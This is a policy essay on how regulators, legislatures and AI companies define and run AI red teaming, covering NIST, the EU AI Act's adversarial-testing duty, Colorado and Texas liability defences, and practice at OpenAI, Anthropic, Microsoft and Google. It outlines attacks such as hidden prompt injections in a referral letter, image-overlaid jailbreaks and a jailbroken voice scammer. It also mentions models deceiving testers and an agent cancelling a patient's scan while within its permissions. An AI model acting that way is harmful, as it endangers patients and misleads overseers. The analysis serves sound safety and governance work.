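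HackerOne, a company that organises freelance hackers to test its clients' systems, made the practical case for the split in *RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024). It argued that non-security flaws often need different people to assess and fix them. The hospital's security team knows what to do if an intruder can log in to the server, but probably not if the chatbot gives worse advice to patients who write in broken English. HackerOne therefore wanted companies to handle reports of non-security flaws separately and to offer "bias bounties", which are rewards for finding unfair behaviour. It had helped Twitter run a public contest of this kind in 2021.

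HackerOne also complained that the order and NIST's request used "AI red teaming" as a general name for several techniques. To avoid confusion, it asked for a technical guide setting out the purpose, method, goals and measures of each kind of test. Its own advice already distinguished AI red teaming from cyber red teaming, where teams often start with little inside knowledge. HackerOne wrote that AI red teamers "cannot approach a model blindly" and need to know its purpose, its setting and its existing safeguards. It recommended engagements of 15 to 60 days and precise targets, because testers given a vague target can submit results that meet its wording but not its purpose.

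HackerOne sells these services and would gain from a guide that recommended them. Its argument is still sound for repairs, but it is weaker for finding weaknesses, because a single weakness can lead to both security and safety failures. Suppose the hidden text in a referral letter causes the hospital's assistant to leave a penicillin allergy out of its summary. An attacker has manipulated the system, which is a security failure, and a patient may receive the wrong drug, which is a safety failure. Two teams with separate instructions might each leave the case to the other.

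CSET (2024) again told NIST that red teaming should cover both safety and security and test more than prompts. It said testers should examine the model, the larger system, how people interact with it and the setting in which it runs, because an otherwise harmless model may leak information once it has access to sensitive data. CSET thought researchers understood these risks least.

CSET also sorted red teaming by who controls it. A developer's staff can design and carry out the whole exercise, or they can design it and have outside experts carry it out. In the most independent form, an outside organisation does everything and the developer only provides access. CSET wanted all three for foundation models and for any system that people's safety depends on. The Profile distinguishes its four types by expertise rather than independence, so a developer's own doctors could count as the experts.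 For a government that wants to rely on the results, who controls the exercise matters more than what expertise the testers have.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also stressed independence in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*. It asked that outsiders who examine models have enough access, expertise and resources to do so properly. It grouped auditing, evaluation and red teaming as "external scrutiny". This suits an argument about access, which all three need, but it does not distinguish auditors from red teams.

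Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) appeared a month after the deadline. It records a workshop at which Elham Tabassi, a NIST official, explained the agency's task. Researchers on one panel asked whether red teaming had to be adversarial or could simply look for flaws. The paper's summary of the definition in Biden's order says that red teaming uses "adversarial methods", but omits the order's qualifier "most often". The writers seem to have expected adversarial methods to be a requirement and read the definition that way.

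Hoda Heidari, a professor at the university, proposed questions that NIST's guidelines should require every red team to answer. Before the exercise, the organisers should state whether they are testing a model alone or the system around it, what threat they have in mind and what would count as success. During it, they should consider whether the testers have the time, computing power and access a real adversary would have. Afterwards, they should decide who may read the report, who can verify it and who will work on the problems. The workshop concluded that effective red teaming needed a "functional definition", including its scope and limits.

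A company that answered Heidari's questions would find it hard to pass off a trivial test as red teaming, even under a broad definition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which runs the Hacking Policy Council, thought in 2023 that NIST's guidance might narrow the order's meaning of the term. The Profile's definition stayed broad. It doesn't include the split the council wanted or require a threat model.

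### CISA, ISO/IEC and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, uses the term in two ways. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces entries from NICCS, the government's cybersecurity training site, which CISA runs. In those entries, a red team imitates an adversary, and a red-team exercise is a simulated attack that reflects real-world conditions. In a November 2024 blog post, CISA described AI red teaming as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, and placed it within testing, evaluation, validation and verification, the ordinary process by which engineers check that software works.

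CISA argued that AI is software, and that testers should build on decades of experience with software instead of inventing a separate discipline. But its description of AI red teaming doesn't mention an adversary, and it calls for a third party, which neither the order nor the Profile requires. Read literally, it would exclude the teams that AI companies employ to attack their own models.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also treat red teaming as a kind of testing. Their joint committee on AI has been preparing a technical specification on red teaming as part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems.

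NIST's work on powerful models has moved towards security. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That September CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which included attempts to jailbreak the models and to hijack AI agents built on them. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks such as sending email or changing a database. Many companies would have called the jailbreaking and hijacking attempts red teaming, but CAISI presented the whole exercise as an evaluation.

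On 8 January 2026 NIST (2026) published CAISI's request for information on the security of AI agents, with comments due by 9 March. CAISI said the replies might inform its technical guidelines and its methods for assessing vulnerabilities. Around the same time, NIST was collecting comments on a draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, the Hacking Policy Council responded by repeating its 2024 request that NIST distinguish cybersecurity risks from problems such as bias and hallucinations, because organisations find, confirm, fix and disclose them in different ways. The council also called red teaming a core part of managing cybersecurity risk.

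Agents make that line harder to draw. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft objected to the government's existing definitions of a security incident, which do not fit an agent that causes harm while acting with permission. Suppose the hospital lets an agent manage its appointments, and the agent cancels a cancer patient's scan to make room for a routine check. Nobody has broken in, and the agent has used only the access it was given. A red team working from SP 800-53 would be looking for an intruder and could easily miss the fault. The Profile's definition covers the fault but doesn't help testers decide where to look.

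## What statutes and the EU AI Act require

Unlike NIST, a legislature can require companies to red-team. It can also adopt NIST's meaning of the term through incorporation by reference, as Colorado tried to do in 2024. Texas used the term without defining it, and the European Union (EU) requires "adversarial testing" instead. Newer laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on what companies publish about their own safety work, or on assessments and audits. Colorado and Texas didn't require red teaming but offered it as a way to escape liability, which changes how much the definition matters.

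### Colorado's borrowed definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was a law against discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a home. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. The Act gave companies an affirmative defence, an argument that defeats a claim even if the company broke the law.

To use the defence, a company had to discover a violation and cure it. It could discover the violation through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review process, or "adversarial testing or red teaming, as those terms are defined or used by" NIST. The company also had to comply in other respects with NIST's AI risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or with an equivalent framework. The company bore the burden of proving all of this.

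The phrase "defined or used" covers every NIST document that mentions red teaming, and those documents disagree about what it means. Suppose the hospital is in Colorado and uses a model to rank applicants for nursing jobs. A test team gives the model pairs of fictional applications that differ only in the year the nurse qualified, and the model nearly always ranks the older nurse lower. The team then removes the dates and finds that the model still infers age from the names of old training courses. The hospital stops using the model until the supplier fixes it. If the attorney general sues the hospital for failing to take reasonable care against age discrimination, can the hospital argue in its defense that it found the problem by red teaming?

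The test can be called red teaming under NIST's Generative AI Profile, because it was structured and found discriminatory outputs. It doesn't meet the definition in NIST's cybersecurity glossary, since nobody imitated an attacker or tested the hospital's defences. NIST's ARIA programme would probably treat the first batch of paired applications as model testing. The follow-up is closer to what ARIA calls red teaming, because the testers were looking for another way to make the model fail.

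The Profile is the most sensible choice, because a defence that covered only simulated break-ins would have been almost useless under a discrimination law. But the attorney general would have had two good objections. The Profile is about generative AI, and a model that ranks applicants may not generate any content. The governor also signed the Act in May 2024, two months before NIST published the final Profile, when NIST's settled definition was still the one in the glossary. The Act required compliance with the "latest version" of NIST's risk framework but specified no version or date for red teaming. A court would have had to decide whether the meaning was fixed in 2024 or changed whenever NIST revised a document. The attorney general could have prevented this dispute by using his power under the Act to make rules on what the defence required.

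The Act did not list the evidence a company would need, but the parts of the defence suggest what the hospital should have kept:

- a dated plan for the test, with the version of the model and the NIST document that the team followed
- the invented applications and the rankings they received
- evidence that the hospital learned of the violation from the test, and when
- a record of the repair, and the results of the same test on the repaired model
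- separate proof that the hospital complied with the NIST framework and the ISO standard, or an equivalent

The last item would probably have taken more work than the red teaming. Testing also carried a risk, because the hospital had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system already in use had caused discrimination. Tests with invented applicants show only that a model can discriminate, but a careful hospital would then check what had happened to real applicants and might have to report itself.

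The borrowed definition of red teaming would rarely have decided a case, and would have mattered mainly when outsiders ran the test, because an "internal review process" earned the same protection. A hospital whose own staff ran the test could have called it an internal review and avoided the argument about NIST.

### The repeal

The Act did not take effect as planned. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, its starting date moved from February to 30 June 2026, and a federal lawsuit challenged it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order blocking enforcement on 27 April. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, also said he would not enforce the original law that summer.

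On 14 May the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repeals the 2024 text and replaces it with rules on automated decisions. The new text does not mention red teaming, adversarial testing or NIST.

The bill repeals the 2024 Act from 1 January 2027, six months after the Act was due to start. The red-teaming defence may therefore have technically existed for the second half of 2026, although the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concludes that the Act "will not take effect". This matters little in practice, since a company would have needed the defence only if the attorney general sued. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the new law too.

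How a company finds a violation does not matter under the new law. If the attorney general thinks the company can fix the violation, he must normally give it notice and 60 days to do so. He can skip this step for companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision for a 60-day cure period expires in 2030. The law would still cover the hospital's ranking model, because the exemption for healthcare organisations does not extend to employment decisions.

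The developer of the ranking model must tell the hospital about the model's "known limitations", including known risks. A developer that tests more thoroughly will know of more limitations and so have more to disclose. Colorado has therefore gone from rewarding red teaming to giving developers a slight reason to avoid it, although a customer may well prefer a supplier who can name the faults in its product.

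### Texas's undefined term

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its prohibitions and penalties are in chapter 552 of the state's business code, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). Under section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The chapter does not define either kind of testing.

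Defining red-team testing would change very little, because the word "including" makes it only one example of testing, and any other test would serve as well. The hospital pharmacists' fixed list of dose questions is plainly a test, whether or not anyone would call it red teaming.

The same subsection mentions NIST in a separate paragraph, which also lets a company escape liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The compliance condition applies to internal reviews, not to testing. A court could still use the Profile to interpret "red-team testing", since the legislature evidently knew about the Profile, but the layout of the clause suggests that a company relying on a test does not have to follow NIST. On that reading, companies have an incentive to describe their work as testing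 whenever they can.

The Texas clause also omits Colorado's requirement to cure the violation. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation in a test and did nothing about it. A court might resist that result, because other parts of the chapter encourage companies to cure violations. The attorney general must give written notice and wait 60 days, and he cannot sue if the company cures the violation, documents the cure and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. A company that doesn't cure faces penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers uncurable.

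A red team would also struggle to find most violations of the chapter, because they depend on intent. For example, a company may not develop or deploy a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove an intent to discriminate. If testers in Texas found a ranking fault like the Colorado hospital's, they would have found a harmful output but not necessarily a violation. The chapter separately protects a defendant when "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way, so a developer may not need the testing defence when a user jailbreaks its chatbot.

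The defence fits the chapter's disclosure rule better. A healthcare provider in Texas must tell patients when it uses AI in their care, usually no later than the day the service begins. If testers posing as patients used a hospital's chatbot and received no notice, the testing would have revealed a possible violation. The hospital would want records much like those in Colorado, showing what the testers did and when they reported it. It would not need to prove that the testers followed any particular method.

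### The EU's duty to test

The EU AI Act goes further than either state because it obliges some companies to test. Article 55 places this duty on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, can do many different tasks. The *General FAQ* from the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains that a model can fall into the systemic-risk class by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, and the model's autonomy or use of tools may be the deciding factor.

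*Recital 114*, in the Act's preamble, explains the duty. Providers should carry out the necessary evaluations, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of models", particularly before they first put a model on the market. They can use internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself.

Biden's executive order required companies to report any tests they ran, but did not require them to run tests. The EU AI Act requires providers to run tests and document them.

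The Act does not define adversarial testing, but the ordinary meaning of "adversarial" excludes some easy forms of compliance. The pharmacists' dose questions probably wouldn't qualify, since nobody is trying to make the chatbot fail. They also test for the wrong kind of harm, because the Act reserves "systemic risk" for large-scale harms from the most capable models, and bad advice at one hospital is not large-scale. The EU's duty is therefore stricter about method than NIST's Profile but covers a narrower range of harms.

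Article 55 is also narrower about who must test. If the hospital builds its letter assistant on another company's model, the article applies to that company, not the hospital. It does not require anyone to test the assistant's connection to email.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they have met these duties until the EU has a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard written to support EU law. A provider that complies with such a standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

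The code appeared on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, and says the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that concerns Article 55.

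In that chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), "model evaluations" refers to a range of methods for assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life. Signatories accept that these methods will often have to be at least state of the art. CSET explains that signatories must run evaluations aimed at each risk they have identified, such as benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies. An uplift study compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

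The Act requires adversarial testing, but the Code treats red teaming as one evaluation method among several. A company could therefore evaluate a model by recognised methods, such as a large benchmark of biology questions for one risk and an uplift study for another, without anyone adapting an attack to the model's replies. It would then struggle to show which part of its evaluation was adversarial testing. A cautious signatory would include some red teaming and record it under that name.

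The Code is stricter about how thoroughly testers must carry out elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix. Signatories must use methods that match both the model's expected use and the capabilities of people who might misuse it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers. Depending on the test, elicitation may involve giving the model more computing time, connecting it to tools, training it further or improving the prompts.

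This comes close to requiring a threat model. If the likely misuser is a criminal group that can retrain a stolen copy of the model, testers who only type questions into the finished product would learn what a casual user could get, but not what the group could. The appendix also treats prompt engineering as one technique that testers use within an evaluation. A company that had only tried a few clever prompts would not have met the standard, even if it called the exercise red teaming.

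The European Commission applies the same approach to AI agents. It says the Code covers a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents, and lists the appendix on elicitation among the relevant parts. So the developer of a model likely to be used to manage appointments should test it with access to tools as well as in conversation. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary because the technology is changing quickly.

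### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", had amended the Act the month before to simplify how the rules take effect.

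If the Commission investigated a signatory, it would first check whether the provider had kept to the Code. A provider that had not signed would have to justify its own methods, and the Commission would judge whether they were adequate. The Commission bases its enforcement on its published guidelines, but these are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a provider insisted that its benchmark counted as adversarial testing, the Commission would therefore decide first, and the Court might later disagree.

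Article 56 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), also requires the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board to monitor regularly whether a code achieves its objectives and to publish their assessment of whether it is adequate. The AI Office should aim to ensure that participants report regularly on their actions and the results. If no adequate code had been ready in time, the Commission could have written common rules instead.

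### Frameworks and audits in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach.

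Under laws of this kind, a developer is held largely to its own definition of red teaming. If it promises in its framework that outside biologists will spend a month trying to get past a model's safeguards, the state can enforce that promise. If it promises "appropriate testing", the state has much less to enforce, which gives developers a reason to write vaguely. Publication gives them a reason to be specific, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare their frameworks.

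Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits. An auditor can check that a company did the testing its framework describes, kept the results and acted on them, which is useful and which a red team cannot do. But an auditor does not have to attack the model, so a company whose framework promises little testing would pass by doing only that much. The auditor can find weak testing only if allowed to judge the framework itself as well as whether the company followed it.

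### Should the law define red teaming?

The argument for a precise definition is strongest where a company can be punished for not complying. A provider that faces a fine of 3 per cent of its turnover should be able to find out in advance whether a benchmark counts as adversarial testing. Regulators can also more easily prove that a company failed to do something specific. And a precise definition stops companies from choosing the cheapest exercise that fits the term, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy worried would happen under Biden's order.

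A definition written into the statute also stays the same until legislators amend it. Colorado tied its defence to documents from NIST, a federal agency, and within a year Trump had ordered a review of NIST's guidance on red teaming. If NIST had withdrawn the Profile, Colorado's defence might have changed without a vote by the state's legislators. Relying on standards from private bodies has a further drawback, because a company usually has to buy an ISO standard to find out what the law requires.

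People who would leave the matter to standards reply that legislatures can't keep up. A definition from 2022 might have described altered images and poisoned data, and one from 2023 might have described typing prompts into a chatbot. Neither would have covered how to test an agent that manages appointments. The EU's approach allows for this, since the Act can keep the term "adversarial testing" while the methods change in the Code and later standards. Fazelpour and colleagues' worry about strict instructions applies here too. A developer that sells the same model in Colorado, Texas and France would also rather follow one technical standard than three statutory definitions.

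Both arguments assume that the definition has some effect, but it has hardly any in the American defences. Texas accepts any test, and Colorado accepted any internal review. Even if Texas adopted a perfect definition of red-team testing, a company could still call a poor exercise "testing" and claim the same protection. The definition would be worth writing only if the legislature offered an additional benefit for red teaming.

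If Colorado had cited the Profile's definition by page and date, that would have settled which NIST meaning applied. But the definition is loose enough that the pharmacists' dose questions would still have counted as red teaming.

It is better to divide the requirements between a statute and a standard. The statute can state the few features of red teaming that Biden's order left out: an active and adaptive search for failures, and a record of whose behaviour or abilities the testers imitate. It can also require testers to keep enough evidence for someone else to check. A dated standard can set out the methods, with a public body responsible for reviewing it. The EU has this arrangement for methods, and the Code's rule on matching the abilities of likely misusers covers part of what the statute would state. But the Code is voluntary, so a provider that has not signed it can propose something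 else.

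## How AI companies define and carry out red teaming

Where a state can hold a developer to its published framework, the developer's definition of red teaming matters a great deal. Most large AI companies have published a definition or description. They disagree about whether red teaming requires an attacker and whether a computer program can do it. Several also use the term for their own exercises, which have little in common.

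### The definitions compared

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *What is Red Teaming?* in 2023, in the same month as Biden's order. The document includes case studies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. It defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Harmful capabilities include dangerous skills such as writing exploits, which fitted the order's definition poorly. The Forum's definition doesn't require an attacker, however, so the hospital pharmacists' 200 questions about doses would meet it.

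The Frontier Model Forum's later *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* uses the order's wording, although it misnumbers the order as 14410. It adds that red-teaming exercises usually differ from capability evaluations in their "level of adversarialness", meaning how far testers simulate a particular threat actor. That brings the term closer to cyber red teaming, but "usually" allows for exercises that simulate no threat actor.

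*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also quotes the order's definition and does not offer another. It uses "red teaming" to cover testing by people, programs or both, inside or outside the company. The order's definition lost its legal force two months after the paper was published.

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) says that red teaming involves "adversarially testing a technological system to identify potential vulnerabilities". Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) treats "red teaming" and "adversarial testing" as synonyms. On that usage, everything Anthropic calls red teaming would count as the adversarial testing that the EU AI Act expects, though the European Commission does not have to agree. Google defines adversarial testing as trying to break your own application with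 input that is malicious or accidentally harmful. This definition includes cases with no adversary, such as a parent's honest question about painkillers.

Google uses "AI Red Team" more narrowly, for a group of security specialists it announced in July 2023. Royal Hansen of Google described red teamers to his colleague Phil Venables as "friendly hackers" who look for security weaknesses. In Help Net Security's interview *Google’s AI Red Team* (2023), the company said it prioritized exercises that simulate an adversary with specific goals. Google Cloud's reason is that defenders usually learn from records of past breaches, but real attacks on AI had been rare, so the team had to invent plausible ones. Security Boulevard's *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks* (2023) quotes Daniel Fabian, who leads the team, as saying that the team also draws on "content abuse red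 teaming" in Google's Trust & Safety department. That department would presumably handle wrong advice about painkillers.

Microsoft's red teaming covers ordinary use as well as attacks. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe red teaming as imitating real-world attacks on whole systems, but add that the person their team imitates may be an ordinary user with no bad intent. They think harmful output that a user gets by accident is probably worse than the same output obtained through a jailbreak.

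NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* divides the term into security and content-based red teaming, and NVIDIA advises people to say which they mean. Security red teaming covers attacks on a model or the system around it, such as model extraction or a prompt injection that exposes data. Content-based red teaming looks for output that breaks a model's rules, written or unwritten. NVIDIA limits this second kind to behaviour "under adversarial manipulation", which excludes a model's answers to honest questions, such as a parent's.

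| Organisation | What testers examine | Who tests | Method | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Systems and products, including data and infrastructure | Experts or programs, in its examples | Structured probing, repeated after fixes | Find harmful capabilities, outputs and threats |
| Ahmad and colleagues (OpenAI) | Models and products at several stages | Invited outsiders, for external red teaming | Mostly prompting, which later feeds automated tests | Find new risks and test safeguards |
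| Anthropic | "A technological system", in practice mostly models | Experts, crowdworkers, the public and other models | Adversarial testing | Find vulnerabilities |
| Help Net Security (Google's AI Red Team) | AI systems and the products that contain them | Security specialists who know AI | Imitating an adversary with a goal | Prepare for attacks |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues (Microsoft) | Models and whole products | An in-house team, with specialists when needed | Imitating attackers and ordinary users | Find safety and security failures |
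| NVIDIA | Models and systems that contain them | Separate teams for language models and for AI security | Security attacks, or manipulation that produces forbidden content | Inform decisions on release |

The companies also disagree about automation. Based on interviews with practitioners, NVIDIA lists "manual" as a defining characteristic of red teaming language models. Yet garak, its free program for testing models automatically, has "red-teaming" in its full name. Anthropic and OpenAI count automated attacks as red teaming.

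### What companies have done under the name

The Frontier Model Forum's case studies show how much red-teaming exercises can differ. Microsoft began testing GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in late 2022, before building it into the search assistant Bing Chat. More than 20 people from fields such as law, security and engineering probed the model without any of Microsoft's own safeguards, looking for as many kinds of failure as possible. Feffer and colleagues note that early work of this kind was closer to open-ended exploration of a model's abilities than to a stress test.

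During Bing Chat's development, more than 50 people tested it in weekly rounds, this time with the safeguards in place. Each week they chose the most important features and risks to test, recorded what they found and passed it to the staff responsible for measuring and reducing those risks. They found problems in the product that were not on their list from the raw model.

Google DeepMind's exercise needed hardly any human testers. One language model wrote roughly 500,000 opening questions likely to provoke a bad answer, the company's Gopher model replied, and a scoring program picked out the harmful replies. The scoring program was the method's weakness because, as Feffer and colleagues explain, such programs learn what counts as offensive from existing collections of examples and can miss kinds of offence not found there.

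Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months in 2023 with leading biosecurity experts, who tested whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. The experts first defined the relevant threats, the obstacles a bad actor would face and the tasks that would show whether a model could remove those obstacles. Anthropic then taught them to jailbreak the model. A biologist can judge whether an answer would work in a laboratory but may not know how to get past a refusal.

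Anthropic did not treat one alarming answer as proof of danger, because an attacker would need precise and reliable help over many steps. The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level information, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Larger models seemed more capable. The exercise therefore measured how much the model knew as well as whether its safeguards held, and Google's AI Red Team would probably consider it a different job from its own.

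### How OpenAI runs external red teaming

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. For GPT-4 it recruited 41 researchers and professionals from fields including chemistry, law, education and healthcare. Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's process, from recruiting red teamers to building tests afterwards.

OpenAI's staff first decide which subjects to test. They consider early results, past problems, the abilities they expect a new model to have and how people are likely to use it. Ideally, each subject comes with a starting question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In healthcare, for example, testers might check whether a model has become overconfident or invents references.

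OpenAI recruits red teamers based on the areas it wants tested. For GPT-4, it prioritized areas such as natural science, cybersecurity and the possibility of a model seeking power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. OpenAI may also look for a mix of ages, countries and languages.

OpenAI then chooses which version of the model the testers will see:

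- An early version without safeguards can show what a model is able to do. But it is harder to use, and its faults may have gone by the time OpenAI releases the product.
- A version with some safeguards shows whether the model itself refuses dangerous requests.
- A nearly finished version also shows whether filters and other defences around the model work, although OpenAI may not yet have switched on its monitoring of users.
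- The released product includes everything, but by then the public has it too.

Suppose the hospital's supplier gave testers only an early version of the chatbot. They might report that it readily writes sick notes in a doctor's name, and the supplier could truthfully reply that the finished product blocks this. If the testers had only the finished product, they might never learn that just one filter prevents it from writing the notes.

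OpenAI's instructions to testers describe the model, its safeguards and how to record results. OpenAI lets testers explore when it wants to discover unfamiliar risks, and can give them a threat model and a fixed format for their findings when it wants to check a known one. The software testers use also affects what they find. Through an API they can send many prompts automatically, while in the ordinary product they see what a customer would see. OpenAI has also built pages that show several replies to the same prompt side by side. Testers usually submit the prompt and reply, the type of harm, and a severity rating with their reasons for it.

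After red teaming, OpenAI's staff compare the findings with the company's policies. If no policy covers a finding, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to develop safeguards and a test for whether the model departs from its approved voices.

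OpenAI turned the red-teaming results for DALL-E 3 into an automated evaluation. Testers had found ways to obtain sexual images, pictures of self-harm and images suited to misinformation. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on some of theirs. Another program based on GPT-4 then checked whether the system refused each forbidden request or rewrote it into an acceptable one before making a picture.

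OpenAI can rerun such a test on every new version with little effort, which is a sensible use of expensive human work. But the rerun is a benchmark made from red-team prompts, and it does not adapt to the model's replies as the human testers did. A good score means the model resists attacks OpenAI already knows about.

Ahmad and colleagues say that independent testers strengthen trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is true up to a point, but OpenAI still picks the testers, chooses the version they test and writes their instructions. CSET's scheme puts this arrangement, in which the developer designs an exercise and outsiders carry it out, at the middle level of independence. The outsiders may report a danger that OpenAI's staff had missed, but the staff decide whether the finding breaks a policy, and OpenAI doesn't have to treat it as a danger.

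Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The work is expensive, and testers may suffer from repeated contact with disturbing material. Testers with research or business interests gain an advantage from seeing a model early. As models become more knowledgeable, fewer people will be able to tell whether an answer is dangerous. They also want red teaming to be combined with thresholds set by someone outside the developer, though their own process includes none.

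### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from this work. The team identifies risks, and the staff responsible for each product fix them.

For every operation, the team records the system it tested, the actor it imitated, the techniques it used, the weakness it found and the impact. In the hospital example, the system is the letter assistant and the email account it can use, and the actor is whoever sent the referral letter. The technique is the instruction hidden in white type. The weakness is that the model can't reliably distinguish a clerk's request from the text of a letter, and the impact is that a stranger receives the appointment list.

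The first lesson is to start from the impact and work backwards. The same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps write fiction. The model's abilities matter too. Testing a small model with encoded instructions would waste time if it cannot read encoded text. Larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were better at following instructions, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to jailbreak.

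The second lesson is that simple attacks often work as well as mathematical ones. Some methods use a model's internal numbers to calculate the best change to an input, but they usually require full access to the model. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the team placed the same sort of instruction on top of an image.

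Many of the worst weaknesses are outside the model. Microsoft's team found an old flaw in the software that a video application used to process files. An attacker could have reached the company's internal systems by uploading a specially made video. Prompting the model would not have revealed the flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore advise teams to look for familiar security holes as well as those that language models introduce. This supports Sinha and colleagues' case for combining AI red teaming with cyber red teaming.

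Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking because a red team can find kinds of harm that nobody has yet defined. For instance, their team tested whether a language model could run a telephone scam. They jailbroke the model, told it about methods of persuasion and connected it to software that recognises and produces speech. This produced a working demonstration of an automated scammer, which no existing benchmark would have led them to build.

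Another of their examples fits the distinction less well. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their sex. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Nobody imitated an attacker, and the team apparently settled the prompts in advance. The test was useful, but it resembles the pharmacists' dose check more than the scam. Microsoft describes red teaming as the imitation of real attacks, but it also uses the term for careful measurement of ordinary use.

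PyRIT, Microsoft's free red-teaming software, can vary prompts, run known attacks and score the replies, but some replies still need human judgement. Scoring by another language model works well for obvious hate speech but is less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where Microsoft's red team has called in specialists. The team has also posed as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm. Only a person can recognise when a polite, factually correct reply is the wrong thing to tell a suicidal patient. Bullwinkel and colleagues find such harms widespread but, partly for this reason, hard to measure.

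Microsoft's final lesson is that the work of securing an AI system never ends. It cites research showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some prompt exists that will elicit it. Training can make a jailbreak harder but can't rule it out. Microsoft therefore aims to make attacks harder through repeated rounds of testing and repair. A team working this way can report that a system has become harder to break, but it can't honestly certify that the system is safe.

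### What Feffer and colleagues found

The best-known criticism of AI red teaming comes from a 2024 study by Feffer and colleagues, which examined six public cases and surveyed research papers. The cases were Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, the DEF CON event and two exercises on versions of Anthropic's Claude. Feffer and colleagues found the cases by searching for reports and news stories, and acknowledge that companies may do more than they disclose.

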